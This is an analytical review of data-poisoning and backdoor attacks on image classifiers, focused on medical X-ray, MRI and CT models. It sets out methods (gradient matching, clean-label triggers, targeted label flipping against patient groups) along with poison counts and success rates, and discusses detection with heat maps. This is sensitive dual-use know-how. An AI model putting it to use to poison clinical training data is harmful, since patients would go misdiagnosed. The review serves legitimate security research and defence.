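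MetaPoison calculates how changing the poison images would affect the model's prediction for the target image only two training steps later, then adjusts the pixels accordingly. Poisons tuned to one network at one stage of training tend to fail on others, so the method averages this calculation over 24 partly trained networks, each at a different stage, and restarts each network with new random weights when it finishes training. As a result, the attacker does not need a known, fixed feature extractor.

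With 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded 40% to 90% of the time on networks trained from scratch, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded on the one pair where the researchers tried it. MetaPoison's images did not need to collide with the target in feature space, at least in the fine-tuning case that the researchers plotted, and there is no simple description of how they mislead the network. The attack also worked on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network from customers, but only a little more than 15% of the time with 250 poisoned images.

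Huang and colleagues describe a variant they call self-concealment, in which the poisoned images come from the target's own class. It worked on nearly every attempt, but they poisoned a tenth of the dataset. The medical equivalent would be to alter correctly labeled pneumonia scans so that the model fails to recognize pneumonia in one particular scan.

### Matching gradients

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 days on a graphics processor to poison ImageNet. The paper's own method takes less than four hours and uses one trained network and only the images the attacker plans to alter, so the attacker doesn't need heavy computing or a copy of the whole training set.

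A gradient is the list of derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights. If the target were in the training set with a false label, its gradient would pull the network toward the false answer. The attacker can't add it, but can alter correctly labeled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. The method minimizes

*B* = 1 − (*g*ₜ · *g*ₚ) / (‖*g*ₜ‖ ‖*g*ₚ‖)

where *g*ₜ is the gradient of the falsely labeled target and *g*ₚ is the sum of the poisons' gradients. *B* is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the overall training gradient keeps some alignment with the target's and the steps are small enough, every step that an honest developer takes also lowers the attacker's loss. Nothing guarantees this in practice, because the attacker tunes the images for only one set of weights. But when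 they tracked a poisoned network, the alignment stayed positive throughout training. In an unpoisoned one it turned negative, so ordinary training pushed the target back toward its correct class.

When only the final layer trains, all these methods turn out to be closely related. For an image labeled "no pneumonia", where *y* is 0, the final-layer derivative (*p* − *y*) · *z* given earlier is just *p* · *z*, and the matching derivative for the constant is *p*. If the poisons' total lines up perfectly with the target's gradient, then

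*z*ₜ = (*p*₁*z*₁ + … + *p*ₖ*z*ₖ) / (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ)

The convex polytope condition requires the target's feature vector, *z*ₜ, to be a weighted average of the poisons' feature vectors. With a single poison, this reduces to *z*ₜ = *z*₁, a perfect feature collision. Gradient matching applies the same idea to every layer, which is probably why it, unlike the other two attacks, still works when the whole network is trained.

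| Attack | What the victim trained | Poisoned images | Success on the chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | Final layer only, dogs and fish | 1 of 1,801 | 100% |
| Feature collision with overlay (Shafahi and colleagues) | All layers, already trained on CIFAR-10 | 50 of about 50,000 | About 60% |
| Convex polytope (Zhu and colleagues) | Final layer only, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 500 | Near or above 50% on most networks |
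| MetaPoison (Huang and colleagues) | All layers, already trained on CIFAR-10 | About 25 of 50,000 | 100% |
| MetaPoison (Huang and colleagues) | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 | 40–90% |
| Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 | 90% |
| Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | From scratch, ImageNet | 0.05% of over a million | 80% |

The numbers in the last column are only loosely comparable, because attack success depends heavily on the test settings. The 90% for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 comes from ten targets, with pixel changes of up to 16 steps out of 255. On a benchmark with 100 targets and a limit of 8 steps, gradient matching with the same number of poisons succeeded 45% of the time on the same type of network and 8% of the time on a quite different type. The older attacks averaged under 3% on that benchmark, so gradient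 matching was still a large advance.

The targets are a bigger obstacle to using these attacks on patients. In the experiments above, the target was one image file that the attacker already had. A patient's next X-ray doesn't exist yet, and it will differ from the last one in posture, breathing and exposure. Huang et al. and Geiping et al. both extended their methods to several targets, but the success rates in the table are for a single target, so they only weakly support the scenario from Abtahi et al., which targets a whole demographic group.

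### Clean-label backdoors

A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't need the patient's scan in advance, only a way to add the trigger to it.

Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images is the most obvious way to build a clean-label backdoor, but it was nearly useless in tests on CIFAR-10. In radiology, an attacker who wants a model to miss pneumonia would put a small mark on healthy scans and leave their "no pneumonia" labels alone. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested this approach with a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of the image. Even with the pattern on 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, about 75 marked images were enough for a very effective backdoor.

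The difference arises because the final-layer derivative is proportional to the error, *p* − *y*. Suppose a network can already classify a healthy scan from the lungs and gives it a 1% probability of pneumonia. The error is 0.01, so training barely changes the weight attached to the mark. Now suppose the attacker has altered the scan so that the network would give it an 80% probability of pneumonia. The error is 0.8, and the change to that weight is 80 times as large. If many such scans share the same mark, the easiest way for the network to classify them correctly is to learn that the mark means healthy.

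The trigger therefore has to be easier to learn than the signs that separate healthy lungs from diseased ones, so Turner and colleagues made the images harder to classify before adding it. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly toward another class. The other, which worked better, added a faint pattern designed to confuse a separate network. With 75 images altered this way, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes.

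That figure applies when the trigger is fully visible and the developer doesn't randomly flip or crop the training images. Random flips and crops made a trigger in one corner essentially ineffective. Turner and colleagues restored the attack by repeating a fainter version of the trigger in all four corners, but they then needed at least 300 images. The models' ordinary accuracy did not appear to change.

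They also checked whether the models depended on the trigger. When they removed it from the poisoned training images, the loss on those images stayed high, so the networks had not learned to classify them any other way. In another experiment, they replaced the confusing pattern with random noise. A little noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it, perhaps because very noisy images no longer contain features that compete with the trigger. In use, the trigger has to outweigh strong evidence, such as a visible pneumonia, and a network trained on images with almost no competing features never learns to give it that much weight.

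A reviewer can't always find the trigger by looking through the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested a hidden-trigger attack, in which the trigger never visibly appears in the training data. The attack uses feature collision to make ordinary-looking images resemble, in the model's feature space, images that carry the trigger. With 800 poisoned images, it worked 69% of the time in a setup like that of the original attack, and as little as 18% of the time on a more widely used network.

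### Choosing the hardest images

Some unaltered images are already hard to classify, such as a cat in an unusual pose. More recent attacks find such images and add the trigger to them. In *Wicked Oddities*, Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who supplies images for one class and knows nothing about the rest of the training data or the victim's network. The attacker runs the images through a public pretrained network and picks those furthest from their nearest neighbors in feature space.

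On CIFAR-10, with 250 of the 5,000 images in the class poisoned, choosing them this way raised the attack success rate of a simple corner trigger from 31% to 90%. On photographs of German road signs, the same trigger's success rate rose from about 6% to at most 10%. Other triggers had higher success rates on the signs but gained less from the selection. Road signs differ more than CIFAR-10 images from the photographs used to train the public network, and X-rays differ even more, so the smaller gain may be the better guide to radiology, though this would need testing. The threat model fits radiology fairly well, since a screening program might contribute only normal scans to a dataset.

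*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the same explanation of why hard images work, and argues for choosing the images and designing the trigger together. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) applies the idea to text classifiers, so it isn't specific to images. *Checkerboard* (2026) instead derives a fixed trigger pattern mathematically from assumptions about the statistics of natural images, without training a substitute network. Those assumptions may not hold for X-rays.

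None of this has made clean-label poisoning as effective as poisoning with false labels. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker, though harder to notice.

### What theory can guarantee

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove two results that put the intuition about triggers on firmer ground. The first concerns ordinary images. If an attacker poisons a share α of the target class in a training set of *N* images, then with high probability

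error on ordinary images ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × error on the poisoned training set + a term that shrinks like 1/√*N*

The multiplier is about 4.1 when 5% of the class is poisoned, and rises only to 6 when half of it is. A network that fits a large poisoned dataset almost perfectly will therefore do well on ordinary images, whatever the trigger is, so a normal accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the attack.

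The second result covers images with the trigger and requires three properties of the trigger. It must push images away from their correct class in a network trained on clean data, which is a formal version of making them hard to learn. It must look much the same on every image. It must also act as a shortcut, meaning that a network trained on the poisoned data responds to the trigger alone about as it does to an image with the trigger added. If these conditions hold and the network fits the poisoned set closely, the backdoor will also work on new images. The bound contains a factor of 1/α, so the guarantee weakens as the attacker poisons fewer images.

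The theorems explain why such attacks can work, but they can't be used to determine whether 300 images are enough. They give upper limits with unspecified constants, and an attack could succeed even where they don't guarantee it.

### Attacks that change only the labels

Label flipping is the reverse of clean-label poisoning, since the attacker changes the labels and leaves the images alone. Flipping labels at random mostly adds noise, so a more careful attacker flips the labels of images that share a feature, and the network learns to associate that feature with the false label.

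Researchers call this a clean-image backdoor, a name so close to "clean-label" that Xu, Yang and colleagues confuse the two in one of the main papers on the subject, *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. They imagine a dishonest annotator who can view the images and mislabel a few of them. The annotator uses an image generator to find a feature that some of the images already have, such as a certain background color. The feature must be easy for a network to detect and unrelated to the classes. The annotator mislabels the images that show it most strongly, and later uses the same generator to add it to other images.

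Across six sets of everyday images, digits and road signs, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average with 0.5% of labels changed, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. An earlier method needed to change 10% of labels to succeed 51% of the time, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points. Accuracy falls because the trigger occurs naturally in some ordinary test images, which the model gets wrong.

In radiology, an attacker could make that side effect the goal. If someone relabeled pneumonia scans as healthy whenever the patient had a pacemaker, the model might learn to miss pneumonia in people with pacemakers, without anyone having to alter a patient's scan afterward. This seems a more direct way to harm a group than any of the clean-label methods. But a radiologist who reread the relabeled scans would see the false labels, whereas finding a clean-label poison would require comparing its pixels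 with the original scan.

### When is a radiology label correct?

Radiologists often disagree about how to label an image, whereas people rarely disagree about photographs of frogs and airplanes. A faint haze at the base of a lung might be early pneumonia, a little fluid or the effect of a shallow breath. Competent readers can label it as pneumonia or not, so either label counts as clean.

An attacker could exploit borderline scans, on which honest readers disagree, without altering a pixel. Suppose a training set has 300 nearly identical borderline scans, and honest readers labeled half of them "pneumonia". Training settles where the errors *p* − *y* (predicted probability minus label) add up to zero, so for identical scans *p* equals the share labeled "pneumonia", here 50%. If the attacker adds 300 similar scans, all labeled "no pneumonia", the share drops to 150 out of 600 and *p* falls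 to 25%. A hospital that flags scans above 40% would then stop flagging scans of this kind. Each added label is defensible, but as a group they are badly skewed. It makes more sense to treat cleanness as a matter of degree, measured by how many independent readers would agree with the label, and to check batches as well as single scans.

Borderline scans could also be suitable for planting a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues look for images that are hard to classify, as borderline scans are, and a dataset of real patients contains plenty of them.

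A label can be correct even when no competent reader would give it from the image alone. For example, a nodule may look like cancer to everyone but turn out on biopsy to be benign. Adding several hundred such nodules to the training data, all real and correctly labelled "benign", could make a model less likely to flag real cancers. This would be poisoning if it were deliberate, but ordinary sampling bias if a hospital had simply sent in its most interesting cases.

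Labels taken from reports describe what a radiologist wrote about the original scan. Such a label stays correct if someone later alters the image slightly, but it may become false, even though nobody has edited it, if someone replaces the image with another patient's scan.

Even a limit on pixel changes gives less assurance that the label is still correct for radiology images than for the photographs used in earlier experiments. A photo of a frog still shows a frog if its pixels shift by 3% of the brightness range. But some lung findings are themselves faint differences in brightness, and radiologists routinely raise the contrast to look for them. A change of the same size could hide a finding, create one, or show up as an odd texture. Any claim that a poisoned scan is clean should be based on readings by radiologists who have not seen the stored label.

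If no one checks a dataset's labels against its images, an attacker who can edit the labels has little reason to use clean-label methods, because changing labels takes fewer images and requires no knowledge of the network.

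## What experiments on X-ray, CT and MRI models have shown

Most researchers who have poisoned medical image classifiers changed the labels as well as the images. Their experiments show that networks easily learn a planted mark from X-rays and brain MRI when false labels reinforce it. These experiments are much weaker evidence about clean-label poisoning, which very few people seem to have tried on medical scans. Most of the experiments also poisoned a large share of the training images, commonly 10% and in one case 40%.

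### A few black pixels on a chest X-ray

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) trained a DenseNet-121, a widely used CNN, on a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health. The dataset holds 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, each labeled for the presence or absence of 14 diseases. The researchers put a small black square on 40% of the training images and relabeled those images to mark one chosen disease as present and the other 13 as absent.

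This trigger makes the model report a disease the patient doesn't have. The researchers considered fraud a possible motive, since a clinic might bill for treating the false disease, or a company might want favorable numbers to get a drug approved.

An attack counted as successful if the model gave the chosen disease a probability of at least 60% on a triggered X-ray that didn't show it. A 3 × 3 square succeeded 99.9% of the time and a single black pixel 100%. But the rate was 57% in a control with clean data, so the trigger's own contribution is smaller than the attack success rates suggest. A 90% threshold separates the attack from the control better, with rates of 99.8% for the 3 × 3 square and 27% for the control.

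Those figures come from the best epoch for the attacker, averaged over four training runs, but the developer decides when to stop training. In the worst epoch, a 3 × 3 square in the center of the image still succeeded 99.4% of the time at the 60% threshold, but only 67% at the 90% threshold. The one-pixel and 2 × 2 triggers were much less reliable in their worst epochs, though they matched the larger triggers in their best epochs. Placing the square at random instead of in the center made little difference.

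The paper's abstract highlights another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the 3 × 3 trigger, the AUROC reached 1.00 on triggered X-rays, counting the attacker's false labels as correct, which means the model had learned the attack perfectly. On clean X-rays the AUROC reached 0.85, the same as in the control, so a hospital that tested the model on ordinary patients would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

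Frequent use of the trigger would noticeably lower the model's performance. The best overall AUROC was still 0.85 when 1 in 1,000 test X-rays carried the trigger, but it fell to 0.76 when 1 in 10 did.

### MedCLIP and a misplaced decimal point

In *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) attacked MedCLIP, a model that learns from chest X-rays and written reports. MedCLIP converts an X-ray and short descriptions of possible findings into lists of numbers, then picks the description whose list best matches the X-ray's.

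Many medical datasets contain only images or only text. MedCLIP trains on them by pairing images and text that share a label, so any X-ray labeled "pneumonia" can be paired with any text labeled "pneumonia". One false label therefore mismatches an image with many texts. The BadMatch attack exploits this by adding a trigger to some of the X-rays used for fine-tuning and flipping their labels.

The experiments also covered a stronger version of BadMatch that begins with a step called BadDist, in which the attacker downloads MedCLIP, trains it to react differently to images containing the trigger, and publishes the altered copy. Because BadDist tampers with the model itself, only the results for BadMatch without it are evidence about data poisoning.

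| Test set and trigger | BadMatch success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays, white square | 98% | 75–79% |
| COVID-19 X-rays, blended photograph | 91–100% | 64–74% |
| Pneumonia X-rays, black square | 34–51% | 74–76% |
| Pneumonia X-rays, blended photograph | 92–100% | 66–67% |

The ranges cover two versions of MedCLIP with different image networks. The squares were 32 pixels wide. The blended trigger mixes broad patterns of light and dark from an everyday photograph into the X-ray, and is much harder to see.

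The black square used as a trigger on pneumonia X-rays probably had no effect. Half of the X-rays in that test set show pneumonia, so if the researchers put the trigger on every test image, a model unaffected by it would still have given the attacker's answer about half the time.

The paper is inconsistent about how much poison this took. The abstract gives the share of mismatched data as 0.05%, the results section gives the poisoned share for the blended trigger as 0.5%, and the conclusion mentions 5%. The appendix lists settings from 0.05 to 0.2, which the published algorithm uses as the probability of poisoning each image. The true share was therefore probably 5% to 20%, with 20% for the white square that succeeded 98% of the time. The abstract's figure is probably too low by a factor of at least 100, which makes it weak evidence that a tiny amount of poison is enough.

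Some of the attacks were short. One successful run with the blended trigger lasted 500 batches of 32 images. If 5% of those images were poisoned, the model saw a poisoned image about 800 times, though some of these could have been repeats.

### Missed pneumonia in chosen patient groups

A backdoor can harm only patients whose scans carry the trigger. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that needs no trigger. Their experiment comes closest to the scenario in which a poisoned detector misses pneumonia in a particular demographic group.

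The researchers used 26,684 frontal chest X-rays from the Radiological Society of North America's pneumonia-detection contest. They trained a DenseNet-121, already pretrained on ImageNet, on sets of about 18,500 of these images. In each experiment they chose one group of patients by sex, age or both, and changed the labels of its pneumonia cases to "no finding" at one of six rates, from 5% to 100%. They did not alter the images. They also flipped labels in the validation set, which developers use to monitor training, but kept the test sets clean.

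To compare groups, they took the false negative rate, which is the share of pneumonia cases that the model misses. They measured the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, and fitted a curve to it as the share of flipped labels *r* increased:

gap ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−α − ν*r*))

Here α sets the starting point and ν measures vulnerability. A group with a larger ν falls behind faster as the attacker flips more labels, while a group with a negative ν does better relative to everyone else.

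The researchers then ran the same poisoned models on two outside collections, CheXpert and MIMIC, with 191,023 and 230,711 usable X-rays.

| Group attacked | ν on RSNA | ν on CheXpert | ν on MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female patients | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Ages 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Ages 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Ages 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |

The bias mostly carried over to the outside X-rays, so the networks had learned something about how the groups look, not just quirks of the RSNA images. The under-20s are an exception because the outside collections contain no children.

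The attacks were less precise when the targeted group resembled another one. Flipping labels for patients aged 60 to 80 also worsened the model's performance on those aged 40 to 60. An attack on girls and women under 20 affected males of the same age (ν = 1.99) instead of the targeted group (ν = −0.18). That may be partly noise, since the researchers warn that ν is unreliable for small groups. They left the over-80s out of the main results for this reason.

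When the researchers targeted female patients, ν for male patients was −3.91, the same size as the value for female patients but with the opposite sign. They describe the attack as highly selective. But with only two groups, if one does worse than the overall rate, the other must do better, so the negative value is not separate evidence that male patients were unaffected.

The paper's subtitle calls these attacks "undetectable", which is too strong. If female patients made up half of the pneumonia cases and the model's sensitivity for them fell from 90% to 20%, overall sensitivity would fall to 55%, which any developer with a clean test set would notice. The claim is more plausible for a group that makes up 2% of cases, but a developer who broke the results down by age and sex would still have a good chance of finding the problem if the test set had enough patients from that group.

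These experiments lend credibility to the outcome Abtahi and colleagues imagine, at least for age and sex, but they don't show that 250 to 300 crafted scans in a million could produce it. Kulkarni and colleagues also relied on plainly false labels, though they point out that these might not stand out among the labeling errors such datasets already contain.

### Brain tumors on MRI, hidden and invented

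In *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, a master's thesis from Turin, Coduri (2025) tried to make neural networks miss tumors. The networks sort brain MRI images into three kinds of tumor and "no tumor". Coduri put a visible 4 × 4 white square on 571 of the 5,712 training images and labeled all 571 "no tumor". The label was correct for 160 of them and false for the other 411.

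Coduri tried two pretrained networks, the small MobileNetV2 and the much larger VGG-16. Coduri trained all the layers on the poisoned data in one version and only the final classifier in the other.

| Network | What trained | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | All layers | 98.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| VGG-16 | All layers | 99.9% | 98.0% | 80.2% |
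| MobileNetV2 | Classifier only | 30.7% | 81.4% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | Classifier only | 9.3% | 94.5% | 89.2% |

The attack on MobileNetV2 when all its layers were trained is the most worrying, because accuracy fell by only two points. The same attack lowered VGG-16's accuracy by about 18 points, which a hospital would surely notice. Coduri suspects the learning rate was too high for VGG-16.

The success rates count only images that showed a tumor. Including tumor-free images would have raised the third figure from 30.7% to 52.0%, because the model's correct answers on those images would have counted as successes. Some of the 30.7% are probably ordinary mistakes, since this model misclassifies about a fifth of clean images.

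Coduri's backdoor mostly failed when only the classifier was trained. Shafahi and colleagues found the opposite with photographs of dogs and fish, where a single clean-label poison always worked if only the final layer was trained. The two results are compatible because Shafahi's attack, feature collision, requires a fixed feature space, while Coduri's backdoor needed the early filters to change until they responded strongly to a white square. Freezing the early layers might therefore protect a hospital from the backdoor but expose it to feature collision, though this would need testing on a medical network. Freezing them also lowered an unpoisoned MobileNetV2's accuracy from 99% to 81%.

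Coduri got similar results with federated learning when some of the simulated hospitals were malicious. The backdoor succeeded nearly 100% of the time when all layers were trained, but did poorly when only the classifier was trained.

Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, planted a backdoor for the opposite error, in which the model detects a tumor that isn't there. They cut three-dimensional brain scans into flat slices and sorted them by whether a tumor was visible. They added a trigger to tumor-free slices amounting to 10% of the data and labeled those slices "tumor".

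One trigger used the black background that surrounds the head in every scan, changing its pixels from 0 to 1, which a person can't see. All three kinds of network the researchers trained gave the attacker's answer every time the trigger was present, and validation accuracy on ordinary slices was 98% to 99%. The other trigger warped the slice slightly with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. It succeeded 96% of the time, with 97% test accuracy.

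These numbers may somewhat overstate how well the networks would classify new patients' scans. The paper doesn't mention keeping each patient's slices together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Neighboring slices look very similar, so a network trained on one is more likely to classify the next correctly.

Nikulins and colleagues also poisoned a skin cancer classifier using pen marks that doctors had already made on patients' skin. They labeled 335 photographs with pen marks as malignant, although 294 showed benign lesions. These photographs made up 10% of the malignant class and 5% of the dataset. The model then classified 96% of test images with the trigger as malignant. The attack required no image editing, and in radiology, the metal markers on X-rays could perhaps serve as similar triggers.

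### The clean-label study, and synthetic scans

Imran, Qureshi and Amerini (2023), in *BHAC-MRI*, appear to be among the very few who have tested a clean-label attack on medical scans. They superimposed a signal on part of a brain-tumor MRI dataset and left the labels unchanged, because earlier medical attacks had mostly relied on false labels, which a person could spot by comparing image and label. They report that the attack worked on a CNN and that a hybrid version worked better.

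The abstract of *BHAC-MRI* mentions poisoning only "a small portion" of the data and gives no success rate, so the study is evidence that a clean-label backdoor is possible in MRI but doesn't show how many poisoned images it takes. *BHAC-MRI* cites a 2019 technique by Barni, Kallas and Tondi for adding a backdoor signal without changing labels, and its attack probably works similarly. If the signal hid a faint tumor or looked like one, some of the unchanged labels might no longer be correct.

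More recent work hasn't filled the gap. Both Coduri in 2025 and Nikulins and colleagues in 2026 still used false labels.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much synthetic training data worsened tumor segmentation, in which a network outlines a tumor pixel by pixel instead of classifying the scan. They trained U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on mixtures of real brain MRI and synthetic scans that an image generator had produced from CT. They use "poisoning" in a different sense, since the experiment involved no trigger and no error chosen by an attacker.

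Their main measure is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Synthetic share of training data | Dice | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.894 | 0.914 |
| 17% | 0.865 | 0.879 |
| 33% | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| 50% | 0.857 | 0.929 |
| 67% | 0.815 | 0.833 |
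| 83% | 0.747 | 0.758 |

The decline was uneven. A model trained on one-third synthetic data did as well as one trained on real scans alone, and sensitivity was highest at 50% synthetic data. The scores also varied widely between scans, with standard deviations for Dice of 0.07 to 0.27, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

The drop at the end may also be due to having fewer real scans. Li and colleagues had 150 real and 150 synthetic scans, so a training set that was 83% synthetic could have included at most 30 real ones. A network trained on 30 real scans would probably do worse than one trained on 150, even without any synthetic scans, and the published comparison doesn't separate this effect from the effect of adding synthetic scans.

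### What the heat maps revealed

Several of these researchers checked whether a backdoor could be exposed by explanation maps, which color each region of an image according to how much it influenced the network's answer. The best-known method, Grad-CAM, calculates how sensitive the answer is to the features in a chosen layer and marks the most influential regions in red.

Nwadike and colleagues produced Grad-CAM maps for a chest X-ray with and without the trigger, a black square. Adding the trigger moved the highlighted area from the center of the lungs toward the breastbone, where the square was. Maps from a middle layer located the square more precisely than maps from the last layer, probably because earlier layers pick up simple patterns such as a few black pixels. The researchers didn't test a trigger placed where a radiologist would expect to find disease. A map that highlighted such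 a spot would look reasonable even if the model were responding to the trigger.

On brain MRI, Coduri's maps showed the same shift toward the white square. The square drew much less attention when only the classifier was trained, which fits the low success rate.

Nikulins and colleagues got a less reassuring result when the trigger was an invisible change to the black background. Two of the three methods they compared, Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient, highlighted other parts of the image instead of the trigger. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's influence by its brightness, so it would probably give a nearly black pixel a low score however much that pixel mattered. The third method, a plain saliency map, doesn't multiply by brightness, and it clearly showed that the network relied on the background.

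The saliency map also contained a hint of the attack when no trigger was present. On an ordinary scan with a real tumor, it showed that the empty background had some influence on the network's output. This result is more useful to a hospital than the others, because staff checking a suspicious model wouldn't normally have a triggered scan to test.

To check the maps more systematically, Nikulins and colleagues took 25 test images per trigger, removed and restored pixels in the order of each map's ranking, and tracked the network's confidence. All three methods correctly located the pen marks on skin. Results for the warped MRI slices were erratic, perhaps because the warping affects the same pixels that show the brain.

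*Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* uses poisoning to test explanation methods. The researchers trained a COVID-19 X-ray model on images with trigger patches and false labels. Because they knew what had caused the model's errors, they could check whether each method identified the cause.

Explanation maps would probably be little help against the attack that Kulkarni and colleagues tested, because a model that misses pneumonia in older patients may still base its predictions on the lungs, which are the correct region.

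### CT, slices and brightness scales

Poisoning experiments on CT classifiers seem to be rare, and there is no CT equivalent of the X-ray and MRI studies described here. CT data were used only to make the synthetic MRI scans that Li and colleagues used. Any conclusions about CT are therefore inferred from the other results, and some of these inferences also apply to three-dimensional MRI.

A patient's scan has many slices, which software has to combine into one answer. If a program analyzes each slice separately and flags the patient when any slice looks like a tumor, an attacker can cause a false alarm with a trigger that works on only one slice, but to hide a tumor the trigger must work on every slice where the tumor is visible. If there are 20 such slices and the trigger works on each with a probability of 96%, it works on all of them only 0.96²⁰, or 44%, of the time, assuming that failures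 on different slices are independent. They probably aren't, since neighboring slices are so similar, and the real figure would then be higher. Even so, success rates for single slices, like those of Nikulins and colleagues, could overstate how easily an attacker can hide a tumor from software that analyzes the whole scan.

A network that takes in the whole volume at once might behave differently, partly because the attacker could spread the trigger over all three dimensions.

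CT also differs in using a standard brightness scale, Hounsfield units, on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. A trigger with a fixed value in these units would look much the same from one scanner to the next, which might help a backdoor work at several hospitals.

However, developers usually keep only part of the scale. A common setting for soft tissue runs from about −160 to 240 and turns everything below that range black. This would erase a slight change to the air around the patient, like the one Nikulins and colleagues made to the MRI background. A setting for lungs includes air but covers about 1,500 units. If the software converts that range to 256 shades of gray, each shade spans about six units, and a change of one unit would usually be lost in rounding.

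MRI has no standard intensity scale, so the same tissue can have quite different values on two scanners, and developers often rescale each scan. Nikulins and colleagues warn that rescaling can turn their altered background back to 0 and erase the trigger. They trained their networks without rescaling, so the 100% success rate may not hold when developers rescale.

### Which results are clean-label

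| Study | Scans and task | Poisoned share | Labels | Trigger needed when the model reads a scan? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues | Chest X-ray, 14 diseases | 40% | Changed | Yes | Up to 99.9% success with a 3 × 3 trigger |
| Jin and colleagues, BadMatch | Chest X-ray with text | Probably 5–20% | Changed | Yes | 34–100% success |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 5–100% of one group's pneumonia cases | Changed | No | More missed pneumonia in most groups |
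| Coduri | Brain MRI, tumor type | 10% | Changed, except on images with no tumor | Yes | 9–99.9% success |
| Nikulins and colleagues | Brain MRI slices, tumor or none | 10% | Changed | Yes | 96–100% success |
| Imran and colleagues | Brain MRI, tumor type | "A small portion" | Unchanged (clean-label) | Yes | Described as effective |
| Li and colleagues | Brain MRI, segmentation | 17–83% synthetic | Not a labeling attack | No | Worse outlines at high shares |

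The near-perfect success rates all come from attacks with false labels, and a clean-label attack with the same number of images may not do as well. Turner and colleagues found a wide gap between the two on photographs. *Checkerboard* reports that newer clean-label methods that avoid heavy computation have been much less effective when the attacker can poison only a few images.

False-label attacks may be easier to find than clean-label ones. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends checking labels to catch false-label attacks and examining the network's internal features to catch clean-label poisons. A hospital that rereads its training scans might catch most of Coduri's 411 mislabeled tumors but none of the images in *BHAC-MRI*.

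The backdoor results also can't show how many patients a poisoned model would harm, since that depends on how many scans carry the trigger. Kulkarni and colleagues' attack needs no trigger, but it mislabeled a known share of one group's pneumonia cases, so its results can't be used to estimate the effect of a few hundred altered images with correct labels.

None of these experiments tested an attack that uses correct labels and no trigger. An insider who could add scans but not change labels would need such an attack to make a model miss pneumonia in ordinary patients. The evidence that it can work comes from experiments on photographs, most of which targeted a single chosen image.

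## Where the figure of 200 to 400 images comes from, and whether it holds

The claim that a few hundred images are enough comes largely from one sentence by Abtahi and colleagues. They write that a CNN needs about 200 to 400 poisoned samples to acquire a backdoor, whether it is trained on 10,000 images or 1 million. If they are right, a hospital gains no protection by pooling its scans with those of 50 others, because the larger dataset takes no more images to poison.

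The paper's abstract gives a different range, saying that 100 to 500 samples can compromise healthcare AI systems in general. A table of attack results lists 100 to 500 samples for CNNs, with success rates of 70% to 95%, and 200 to 400 for vision transformers, with rates of 65% to 85%. (A vision transformer is a newer kind of image network that cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another.) So the sentence about CNNs uses the table's range for vision transformers. This may be a slip, and it wouldn't matter much if the cited studies supported either range.

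A footnote to the table defines the success rate as the percentage of "trigger-conditioned inputs" that produce the malicious behavior, so both ranges apply to backdoors that need a trigger in the patient's scan. The table doesn't separate attacks with correct labels from attacks with false ones, and it has no row for attacks without a trigger, like the one in the pneumonia scenario.

### What the cited studies tested

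For CNNs, the citation is to *BadNets*, a 2019 journal article by Gu, Liu and colleagues. It is the later version of an early and influential paper on backdoors, also called *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The 2017 *BadNets* examines whether an outside company paid to train a customer's network could hide a backdoor in it.

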